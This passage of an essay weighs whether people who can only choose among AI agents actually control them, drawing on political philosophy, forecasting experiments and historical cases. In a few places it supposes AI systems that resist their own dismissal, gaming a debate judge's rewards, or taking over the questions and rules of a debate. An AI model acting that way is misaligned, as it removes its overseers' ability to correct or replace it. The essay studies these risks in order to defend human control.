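An AI assistant that has worked for someone for years may have a record of her contacts, her projects and how she likes things done, which a new assistant would have to learn. She may also have lost the ability to manage without an assistant. A firm that dismisses its bookkeepers and hands the accounts to an AI system can't do them itself while it looks for a replacement. If this growing dependence adds 200 a year to an initial switching cost of 500, the cost reaches 1,500 after five years, and the loss the customer will tolerate rather than switch rises from 50 a year to 150. The supplier also has a reason to increase the switching cost, for example by designing the service so that records are hard to move.

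Some users grow attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to the old model again, but it withdrew GPT-4o a second time in February 2026. The protesters used what Hirschman calls voice, and it worked for a while, but the company kept the power to decide. These users wanted to keep their agent, so the episode doesn't show how hard it is to remove one that people have rejected. It does suggest that some people lose much more by changing models than the time it takes to set up a new account. If an agent had enough users like that, they would resist its dismissal without the agent having to do so.

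The law could make changing agents easier. Data portability rules, such as Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, let people take personal data from one service to another. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that these rules leave a gap, because a platform can hand over a user's data and still forbid her to let an AI agent use her account. They propose a *delegation right*, which would let an account holder authorise an automated agent to do only things she may already do herself. She could withdraw the permission at any time.

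Without such a right, the platform partly controls which agents a user can choose. Zhang and Xu discuss the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, over agents that shop on a user's behalf. An agent that compares products can save the user time, but it may strain the platform's systems or bypass its advertising. Privacy matters more in a dispute between the messaging service WeChat and Doubao, an AI assistant from ByteDance, because an agent that reads a user's messages also reads what the user's friends wrote.

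In Zhang and Xu's model, users and agent companies invest too little if a platform can shut out any agent. If users can bring in any agent they like, the companies spend too little on safety, because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu therefore propose protecting only certified agents from being shut out. These agents would have to keep logs, limit the data they collect and stay within usage limits on the platform. A platform that did the certifying could use safety as an excuse to favour its own assistant, so they suggest independent auditors under public oversight where that risk is serious. Their simulations illustrate the model and don't estimate how much any real platform's users would gain.

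A delegation right would help a user replace her agent, but it wouldn't transfer what the old agent had learned about her or restore skills she had lost. The right also depends on someone else to carry out the dismissal. Under Zhang and Xu's proposal, withdrawing permission should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any task it has under way. That works as long as the platform controls the credentials and the agent can't get around the platform. If the agent also ran the platform's security, the user would depend on it to accept its own dismissal, much as voters depend on a defeated government to give up command of the army.

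## Is choosing among agents a form of control?

Even if a dismissed agent always left, choosing might not amount to control. A passenger who can pick either of two taxis, but must then go wherever the driver likes, has not chosen the destination. The argument that the power to choose an agent always works this way has three premises.

1. To control events, a person has to set a direction that the events then follow.
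2. Someone who chooses between agents sets only who will act.
3. What happens after that follows the agent's will.

If all three are true, choosing between agents isn't control. Critics of elections have made versions of this argument since the eighteenth century.

### Free only on election day

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau says the English are wrong to think they are free, because their nation "is free only during the election of members of parliament". He thinks a law has to express the people's own will, and that nobody can will something on another person's behalf. A deputy may happen to want what the people want, but electing him doesn't make his will theirs. Rousseau concludes that a law the people haven't ratified in person is not a law.

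Rousseau has no objection to choosing officials. The people may appoint officers to carry out the laws and remove them whenever they like, since these officers only apply a decision the people have already made. He wants regular assemblies to open with two votes, one on whether to keep the present form of government and the other on whether to leave the present officers in charge. He objects to choosing officials without directing them, but his remedy is for citizens to make the laws themselves, which doesn't help a principal who handed over the work because she couldn't understand it. He also doubts that any people can still exercise these rights unless its city is very small.

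The American anarchist Lysander Spooner applied a similar argument to the US Congress. In *No Treason, Vol. VI*, he argues that a man who may choose a new master every few years is still a slave, because each new master has the same absolute power as the last. Spooner also denies that members of Congress are the voters' agents, because someone I can neither control nor hold responsible is not my agent, even if I appointed him. He adds that a principal must answer for what his agent does within the powers he gave him, whereas nobody can make individual voters answer for an act of Congress.

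Spooner's case depends on rulers having absolute power. His main evidence is a clause in the US Constitution under which nobody may question members elsewhere about what they say in Congress. That clause protects a member from lawsuits over a speech, but voters can still remove him for it. Where courts can strike down laws, or a constitution bars a government from making some decisions, changing rulers is less like changing masters.

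The philosopher Herbert Marcuse reached the same conclusion by considering what people want. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he writes that "free election of masters does not abolish the masters or the slaves". He thinks the number of options matters less than what the options are and what people pick, and that modern society creates many of the wants that guide their choices. He accepts that only individuals can say in the end what they truly need, but he doesn't regard their answer as their own while others manipulate them. This makes his claim hard to test, since he could discount anything a contented voter told him.

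### Nozick's Tale of the Slave

In the best-known modern version, *The Tale of the Slave* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick tells a story in nine stages and asks the reader to imagine being the slave.

1. A brutal master does whatever he likes to you.
2. He becomes kinder and beats you only for breaking stated rules.
3. He has many slaves, and shares things out among them by need, merit and so on.
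4. He makes his slaves work for him only three days a week.
5. You may work anywhere you like, as long as you send him three-sevenths of your wages. He can change that share, call you back in an emergency, and forbid risky activities such as mountain climbing.
6. He lets his other 10,000 slaves vote on all these matters, but not you.
7. You may join their discussions and try to persuade them.
8. You may also write down a vote, which they will look at only if they split 5,000 to 5,000. They never have.
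9. They count your vote along with theirs.

Nozick then asks which step made this no longer the story of a slave. The last step, from stage 8 to stage 9, changes less than it seems to, because at both stages your vote affects the outcome only when the others tie. If each of the other 10,000 voted by tossing a coin, they would tie about once in 125 votes. If each had a 51% chance of voting yes, they would tie about once in 930, and if each had a 55% chance, practically never.

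According to Essential Scholars (2023), the story's point is roughly that having a say doesn't help the individual, since only the majority's decision carries weight. An article on Econlib, a libertarian economics site, answers Nozick's question with "nowhere". It argues that by stage 9 you are an equal slave, and that you remain one as long as the majority's power has no limits.

One objection is that the question is a trick. Many small steps could add up to freedom even if no single step did, just as a bald man can become hairy though no single hair makes him so. But this shows only that you could be free at stage 9, and the arithmetic about ties suggests that your vote contributes little to whatever freedom you have.

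Schwember and Fuentes Caro (2025), in *La abolición de la política*, object that Nozick leaves out most of what makes representative democracy different from slavery. Public opinion influences representatives between elections. People who argue in public have to give reasons that others might accept. Voters can reward or punish representatives at the next election. Schwember and Fuentes Caro think Nozick overlooks this because he agrees with Rousseau that being represented means giving up the decision.

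The point about elections does little to weaken Nozick's argument, because the 10,000 seem to vote on policies directly, which gives them more power than choosing representatives would. Public argument is a better answer to him, since someone who persuades thousands has far more influence than one vote provides. But Nozick allows for persuasion at stage 7, and he remarks that a kindly single master might listen to his slaves too. Schwember and Fuentes Caro admit that their defence of representation would matter little if, as libertarians tend to believe, people had nothing they needed to decide together.

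The tale lacks two things that matter more for selection power, a right to leave and limits on what the majority can decide. It is also about one member's control over a group, whereas the three premises are about a principal's control over its agent. Together, the 10,000 control a great deal. The tale therefore gives good reason to doubt that an electorate's control belongs to each voter, but it has little bearing on a patient choosing a surgeon on their own.

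### Choosing an agent for what it will do

The second premise is false when the chooser knows what the candidates would do. If one candidate for mayor will build a river wall and the other will restore the marshes, voters direct how the town defends itself against floods by choosing between them.

They can do this for only a few matters at a time. Suppose a voter has a view on ten yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and an election with two candidates offers her two of them. If each candidate's agreement with her on each question is a coin toss, a candidate picked at random will agree with her on five questions on average. If she knows all their positions and picks the candidate closer to her own, the average rises to about 5.9. With ten candidates, it is about 7.4. She has some control over policy as a whole, but not much over any particular question unless she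 chooses a candidate on that question alone.

She also can't choose a candidate based on his answer to a question nobody has asked yet. The premise is therefore closest to true for unforeseen problems, when a principal most needs an expert.

The third premise leaves out that agents think ahead to the possibility of dismissal. The strongest example is Ingham's autocrat, whose central banker would set whatever interest rate the autocrat wanted, so the banker's own will doesn't determine the rate. But the incentive models described earlier show that fear of dismissal can be an unreliable control when the principal sees little of the work.

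A simple formula combines the two replies. Take a yes-or-no decision on which the two candidates disagree. Let a be the probability that the chooser picks the candidate who agrees with her. Let s be the probability that the winner does what she wants even if he disagrees, because he is afraid of losing his job. Her control over the decision can then be measured as the chance of a "yes" when she wants one, minus the chance of a "yes" when she doesn't. This comes to

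control = s + (1 − s)(2a − 1)

The principal's control is 1 if the decision always follows her wishes and 0 if her wishes make no difference. If she picks the right candidate two times out of three and s is 0.3, her control is about 0.53. Picking at random would lower it to 0.3, all of it from the winner's fear. If she picks correctly two times out of three but the winner fears nobody, s is 0 and her control is about 0.33, which comes entirely from choosing well.

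### Identical candidates and changing wishes

When two candidates agree on the question, picking one of them can't affect the decision, so only s is left. A voter who faces two such candidates may have no control or a great deal. Suppose two neighboring cafés both serve tomato soup. If they serve it because their owners like it, a customer who wants lentil soup can't get it at either one. If they serve it because customers like it, both will switch to lentil when tastes change. In that case customers control the menu, even though her choice of café makes no difference on any given day.

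It is therefore a mistake to judge people's control by whether they get what they want. Suppose a town wants quiet evenings, and its council makes the bars close at eleven. Ten years later the town wants a livelier centre and elects new councillors, who keep the same closing time. Before then, residents could easily have believed that the evenings were quiet because of their votes. They learn only after their wishes change that their votes had no effect, or at least less effect than something else, such as a national licensing law.

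The opposite mistake is to assume that a principal controls everything that varies with her wishes. A doctor who prescribes whatever patients ask for gives them control over their prescriptions but may reduce their control over their health. Ingham's ignorant investor has the same problem. Control over results is usually what matters to a principal who hired an expert because she knows little.

### Does being able to leave end a master's power?

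The political philosopher Philip Pettit offers a stricter account of control. He defines freedom as *non-domination*. *The Limits of Popular Control over Government* summarises his concept of domination as subjection to interference that one doesn't control. On this view, someone with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could. The slave at Nozick's second stage is better off than at the first but no less dominated.

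Interference that people control doesn't dominate them. Pettit (2013) writes in *Democratic control* that people control the state if their influence over it is "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious" and pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. Roughly, each person must have a share in the influence, it must not be something others can stop, and it must make a difference. The direction matters because influence alone can be what *On the People's Terms* calls wayward. For example, somebody who jogs a painter's elbow changes the picture but doesn't decide what it will show.

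Choosing a master doesn't obviously meet these conditions. Suppose a landlady reads her lodger's letters. If he can move tomorrow, at no cost, to a house where nobody would read them, she can continue only as long as he puts up with it. If moving is expensive, she can continue for longer, like any supplier whose customers face a switching cost. If every landlady in town reads letters, he can choose only who reads his. Moving also doesn't help with the letters she has already read.

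The power to leave therefore ends domination only if the lodger can reach somewhere acceptable, where nobody holds the same power over him, before the worst harm is done. Otherwise, as Spooner says, leaving only changes who dominates him. Competition for lodgers might lead some landladies to stop, but they could start again if their rivals closed down or came to an agreement with them.

Citizens can't leave for a place without a state. Pettit argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that a state has no acceptable alternative to existing either, so it doesn't dominate people merely by continuing to exist. It can still dominate them by how it governs, which he wants them to control.

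According to an article by IEET, a technology think tank, Pettit considers periodic elections to representative assemblies the only feasible way to give people this influence, partly because voting on everything would soon become a chore. But he recognises that a "sticky minority", such as a religious or ethnic group, can lose vote after vote. Its members then have hardly any influence even though they have as many votes as anyone else, much like the slave whose ballot matters only in a tie.

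Other writers doubt that even Pettit's full scheme would be enough. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* argues that legislators have so much more power than ordinary citizens that citizens' influence isn't unconditioned. *The Limits of Popular Control over Government* concludes that popular control can't prevent a government from dominating people unless one accepts some controversial assumptions. Both objections apply with more force to a principal who can only choose among agents, because they arise even for Pettit's scheme, which adds other institutions to elections.

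### Who decides what is on the menu?

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl made control of the agenda one of his criteria for a fully democratic process. Citizens must be able to choose which matters they decide. They may delegate some decisions to others, provided they can take them back.

A principal who can only accept or refuse offers can lose a lot to whoever makes them. Suppose the residents of a housing estate would like to spend £100 a week on its gardens. The gardening firm wants as much money as it can get, and it writes the proposal they vote on. If they refuse, last year's contract continues at £60. The firm proposes £139. That is £39 more than they want, but refusing would leave them £40 short, so they accept. If refusal meant no gardening at all, the firm could ask for £199.

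The outcome in this example does vary with the residents' wishes. If they wanted £110 instead of £100, the firm would propose £159. But the firm always gets the outcome it prefers within the range the residents will tolerate. The residents would do better if any of them could propose an amendment, or if a second firm could bid. Even a better fallback would help. If last year's contract had been £90, the firm could ask for only £109.

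Candidates who set the options can also keep an issue out of an election. If both main parties support the same pension rules, voters can reject those rules only by voting for someone who probably won't win. Voters are less restricted when outsiders can add issues, as Gladstone did in his 1879 campaign by raising one that his own party's leaders wanted to leave alone.

### Whose control is it?

Researchers who study autonomous weapons use a related concept, *meaningful human control*. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013 and that it still has no generally accepted definition. The most influential philosophical account, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), sets two conditions for it.

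- *Tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation.
- *Tracing*: it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who properly understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

Liu and Xu trace the account to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Neither of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions requires anybody to operate the system from moment to moment, so someone who only chooses among agents could meet them. Liu and Xu also want people to understand how the system decides, which a weak judge can't do, and to be able to step in effectively when it goes wrong.

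Suppose an airline lets a passenger choose between two pilots for a flight to Oslo. She chose the destination when she bought her ticket, and she will notice if the plane lands somewhere else. The pilot decides everything in between. She can't judge his flying, and she can't replace him after takeoff. The plane still responds to her main reasons, which are to reach Oslo and to stay alive, and its actions are easy to trace to somebody who understands the plane. The flight is therefore under meaningful human control, exercised by the pilot rather than the passenger.

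A passenger who chooses between two pilots is safe mainly because the pilot has passed demanding tests and will be on the same plane. If he could escape by parachute and had a reason to crash the plane, choosing between two names wouldn't protect her. A principal can therefore be safe without control, as long as the agent shares her interests or somebody else controls him.

If two autopilots made by different companies replaced the two pilots, nobody on board may understand either of them, so tracing would have to lead back to the people who built them. A system that responds to its maker's reasons, and that its maker understands, might meet both conditions even though the customer who chose it controls very little. This is a serious worry for firms that buy AI advisers, because Park found that the vendor has already trained in values that the buyer's instructions may not change.

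Tracing also gives some support to Spooner. A voter who chose a government because she liked its leader's smile probably doesn't understand what that government will do, and most people would hesitate to blame her for its mistakes.

### Four tests

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any power to choose. The first comes closest to defining control, and the other three help explain why a chooser has or lacks it.

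| | Voters | Customers | Debate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do outcomes vary with the chooser's wishes? | Partly for the electorate, hardly at all for one voter | Prices do, but honest work often depends on someone who can check it | Yes in training, though systems learn what the judge rewards, which may not be what she wants |
| Who sets the menu? | Mostly parties and candidates, but newcomers can stand | Firms, referring doctors and insurers, though a customer can often refuse them all | The debaters propose the answers, and whoever runs the debate sets the question |
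| Can the chooser tell the candidates apart? | To some extent, from results that also reflect luck | By price easily, by quality often not | Only slightly better than guessing for individuals in the largest experiment with people, and better with a good critic whose claims the judge can check |
| Can the chooser reverse the choice? | At the next election, if the government leaves | Next time, at a cost, but not after an operation | Yes, until somebody acts on the answer |

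A good result on one test doesn't make up for a bad result on another. A customer who can leave her garage at any time gains little if all garages look equally honest to her, because she won't know when to leave or where to go. A voter who can tell the candidates apart perfectly is no better off if none of them offers what she wants.

The tests also must be applied to each matter separately. The passenger has nearly full control over where she lands and almost none over how the pilot handles a storm. Voters may be able to stop a tax they hate but have no effect on how a ministry writes its contracts.

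The debate judge does well on the last test mainly because the developers hold other powers. They decide which questions the systems debate, what the rules are and when training stops, and they can go back to an earlier version if they kept one. Irving and colleagues assume in their proposal that somebody has these powers. If the systems took over those decisions too, the judge could still name winners, but she would be choosing between answers to questions the systems had picked, under rules they had written.

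## Does the power to choose make a handover legitimate?

A principal who has little control over an agent may still have given it the right to act. People often defend elections this way, saying that voters chose the government even if they decided little else. *Legitimate* can mean that an agent has a right to decide, so that people ought to comply with its decisions, as with an honest judge whom everybody hates. It can also mean that people accept the agent, whether or not it has that right, as with a popular usurper.

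### Consent and the man on the ship

The usual argument that choosing a ruler gives him the right to rule is based on consent. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), describes the version philosophers defended in his day. On this view, people are born equal and owe obedience to nobody unless they have promised it. The promise is conditional, so a ruler who fails to provide justice and protection releases his subjects from it. Hardly anyone remembers making such a promise, but defenders say people make it tacitly by staying in a country they could leave.

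Hume replies that staying can count as consent only if a person thinks the matter depends on his choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages cannot really choose to leave. We might as well say that a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on his ship, though others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he jumped off. The argument from staying would also imply that people who stay under a usurper with a well-disciplined army have promised to obey him, which nobody thinks.

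Hume is skeptical of elections too. He says that either a few great men decide for everyone, or a crowd follows a ringleader whom hardly any of them know. When England changed its king in the Revolution of 1688, a majority among seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. Modern electorates are far larger, so this part of his objection is weaker today. He calls consent the "best and most sacred" foundation a government can have, but thinks that governments very rarely have it.

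Suppose the man on the ship wakes up and the crew lets him vote for one of two captains. He rates life under the first at 30 and under the second at 10, so he votes for the first. He would cast the same vote whether he rated being back on land at 0 or at 90. His vote shows which captain he prefers, but not whether he agrees to be at sea. To find that out, the crew would have to add going ashore to the ballot.

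Consent can be valid even when there is no good alternative. A patient with a burst appendix will probably die without surgery, but her consent is still valid. She can refuse, and the surgeon didn't cause her illness. A man who is at sea because somebody put him there is in a different position. It therefore matters who removed the option of having no agent. If a firm's owners freely decide to hand their accounts to an AI system and then pick one of two systems, they have consented to both the handover and the system. Citizens whose government makes a similar handover without asking them, and who may then vote on which system to use, have consented to much less.

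One group's free decision to hand over power doesn't settle whether the handover is legitimate for those who come later. Hume points out that generations overlap, so people are always being born under arrangements that others made. His best example of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. A principal who can't judge her agents may have been free to refuse them all, but unlike the foreigner, she doesn't know what she has accepted.

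### Could an agent have authority that nobody gave it?

Hume thinks we should obey governments because society couldn't survive without them. He thinks basing this duty on a promise adds nothing, because we have to keep promises for the same reason.

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends a more general account, the service conception of authority, which also doesn't require consent. Its main condition is the *normal justification thesis*. As *The Service Conception* explains it, this says roughly that one person has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by letting the first one's commands guide her.

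Suppose Tom often has to decide whether it is safe to take two medicines together. He is right 60% of the time on his own, and his pharmacist is right 90% of the time. If he follows her instructions only when he agrees with them, he will do what he would have done anyway and still be right 60% of the time. To do better, he has to let her judgement replace his. On Raz's account, she then has authority over him in this matter.

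This condition doesn't require Tom to have chosen her. It would still be met if the health service had assigned her to him, if he could never replace her, or if she were an AI system. A handover that left people with neither choice nor control could therefore be justified, as long as they acted better on their own reasons under it. An agent that was right only half the time would have no such authority over Tom, even if he had picked it from a long list.

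Raz limits this with a second condition, that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Most people would say choosing a husband or a religion fails this test. Even a very competent agent would then have no authority over such choices, so his account supports handing over decisions about medicines more than it supports handing over every decision.

Choice can still matter when several candidates meet the main condition. If a second pharmacist is right 85% of the time, Tom would do better with either one than alone, but he can't follow both when they disagree. Hume notices the same difficulty with kings: he thinks people have a very strong duty to obey some government, but that it is often unclear which prince they owe it to. He gives a lot of weight to who already holds power. A vote seems a better way to settle this. It could give one of several qualified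 agents the right to act, but it couldn't make an unqualified agent qualified.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. Tom would be foolish to ignore his pharmacist, but it doesn't obviously follow that she may demand his obedience, or that he wrongs her by skipping a dose. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's normal justification thesis also fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Many people think they should obey a law because they had an equal say in it, even if they consider it mistaken, and the thesis doesn't give them that reason.

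Weak principals often can't tell good agents from bad ones, so a handover could meet Raz's conditions without the people affected being able to find out.

### How little control people need before they accept an agent

People may accept an agent much more readily if they have a small say in what it does. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) studied this with forecasts. Participants received nine facts about each of 20 real high school students and estimated each student's percentile rank on a maths test. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, and could rely on their own estimates or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

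The first study had 288 participants, including a group who had no such choice and simply saw the model's forecasts. The second had 816. The researchers varied how much people could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it.

| What people could change | Chose the model: first study | Chose the model: second study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | not tested |
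| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

Permission to change the model's forecasts by up to two percentiles raised acceptance by 21 percentage points, although a change that small hardly matters when the model is typically off by 17.5 percentiles. People changed the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control but not necessarily more of it. In a further study, permission to make small changes also raised the share of people who would use another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, so the effect isn't limited to algorithms.

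These participants had a little power to direct, which a principal who can only choose among agents lacks. The experiments therefore don't show that choosing between two agents would have the same effect. The stakes were also small, and someone handing over medical decisions might want to make adjustments larger than two percentiles.

### Elections that the government is sure to win

Authoritarian governments often hold elections that they have almost no chance of losing, and some still falsify the results. Arbuzova (2025) asks why. In a survey experiment with a representative sample of Russian voters, she found that information about high turnout raised trust in the government and information about low turnout reduced it. A government may therefore gain from a reported result even if it was going to win anyway. Her evidence also suggests that protests against a pension reform in 2018 influenced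 where fraud took place.

These effects came mainly from government supporters and people who believed elections were honest, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Do Election Results Shape Legitimacy Perceptions in Autocracy?* (2026). Such elections seem to strengthen existing support more than win over opponents.

Elections also seem to make a ruler acceptable only while people believe in them. *Electoral Manipulation and Regime Support* (2021) reports an experiment, conducted after Russia's 2016 elections, in which voters withdrew support from ruling-party candidates who committed fraud. The government's strongest supporters reacted most. A ruler who relies on elections for acceptance therefore has a reason to avoid fraud, or at least to hide it. Surveys in authoritarian countries need some caution, since people may not say what they think of the government.

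### Why the chooser may get the blame

Whoever chose an agent can also be blamed for its mistakes. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens to people who operate automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over a system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

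One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators switched off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room didn't show the water level in a crucial tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

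Similarly, after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's original emergency braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, didn't work while Uber's software was driving. The driver may have been watching a video, so she may have been at fault, but she was far from the only person responsible.

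Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the public heard about these accidents only after months of investigation, and that the operators could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned.

Someone who only chooses an agent may be even easier to blame than an operator. Suppose a hospital board has to pick one of two AI systems to schedule its nurses, and a patient dies on an understaffed ward. The minutes show who voted for the system, but nobody can explain why it scheduled only two nurses that night. The vendor can truthfully say the board chose its product. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against placing human experts in chains of AI agents "merely to absorb liability". The board deserves some of the blame if it knew it couldn't judge either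 system and could have kept its old scheduling method, but less if somebody else had already ruled that method out.

### How the British monarch stopped choosing prime ministers

The British monarch has appointed prime ministers for centuries but now has almost no power to choose them. In the nineteenth century the choice was partly personal. The Spectator (1963) wrote that royal favour had made Lord Rosebery prime minister, and that about thirty years earlier the Crown had tried to do the same for Lord Granville. That attempt failed, which suggests that even then a monarch couldn't appoint just anyone.

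By the twentieth century, the monarch chose a prime minister on advice about who could best keep the existing government together. *Queen Elizabeth and her 12 Prime Ministers* (2015) describes two times when the Conservative leadership fell vacant between elections. In 1957 the Queen consulted senior Conservatives and invited Harold Macmillan to take office. When he resigned in 1963, she appointed Lord Home (later Sir Alec Douglas-Home) in much the same way. According to *How the Queen's constitutional role shifted over her reign*, most people understood that her task was to endorse the party's decision rather than make her own.

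The Queen seems to have liked the result in 1963. The Spectator's *The Queen's sole blunder* quotes her private secretary, who recalled that she thought "Thank God" when she received the advice, because Home was an old friend. But as with the town whose bars closed at eleven, getting what she wanted doesn't show that she controlled the outcome.

Some people blamed the Queen anyway. NZPA-Reuter's *Queen's Role In P.M. Choice Criticised* reports that the journalist Paul Johnson called her a party to a conspiracy to impose Home on the country. He reasoned that the right to appoint a prime minister was the monarch's, so she was at fault if Home was unsuitable. Others blamed the senior Conservatives who had organised the consultation, whom the former party chairman Iain Macleod called the "magic circle".

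The dispute discredited the old method, and in July 1965 the Conservatives elected their leader for the first time, choosing Edward Heath. This left the monarch almost no discretion, although the question of the monarch's role can arise again when an election gives no party a majority, as in February 1974. According to the Institute for Government, the King still holds the power to appoint the prime minister, but when a prime minister with a majority resigns, the governing party identifies the successor.

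The ceremony of appointing a prime minister has changed much less than who makes the choice. The monarch kept the formal authority, but the real authority passed to party leaders and then to the party's own elections. The appointment is still useful because it shows everyone who is prime minister. In 1963 the public could still believe that the Queen had made a decision that others had largely made for her. Few people now think the monarch picks the winner, which protects the monarch from blame.

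### When acceptance is deserved

People who accept an agent because they have a small say may have good reason to do so. In a third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 818 people made two rounds of forecasts and chose their method for the second. Those who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who used the model alone (18.2). Those who relied on their own judgement were off by 24.5. People chose their own methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but using the model probably helped people do what they were trying to do. By Raz's main condition, that gave them reason to follow it. They also knew exactly how much they could change, so nobody had misled them about their control.

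Russian voters who trust their government more after hearing about high turnout have weak grounds for doing so. The turnout report may be false, and even a true one is little evidence of how well the government governs. Acceptance is better founded when people know how much power they have and would withdraw their support if the agent served them badly.

The same choice can therefore give people a little control and also make them accept a handover, and the two can support each other. If soldiers and officials accept an election result, a defeated government is more likely to leave, so the vote gives people more control.

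But acceptance can also make it easier to take control away. In the second forecasting study, people accepted the model about as readily when they could change its forecasts by two percentiles as when they could change them by ten. A company that only wants customers to accept its system therefore has little reason to offer them more than two. In the third study, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round chose to use it without any changes in the second, compared with 12% of those who had not. Part of that gap may have arisen because those who could not adjust the model got no feedback on forecasts of their own. Still, having some control in the first round seems to have made some people more willing to give it up in the second.
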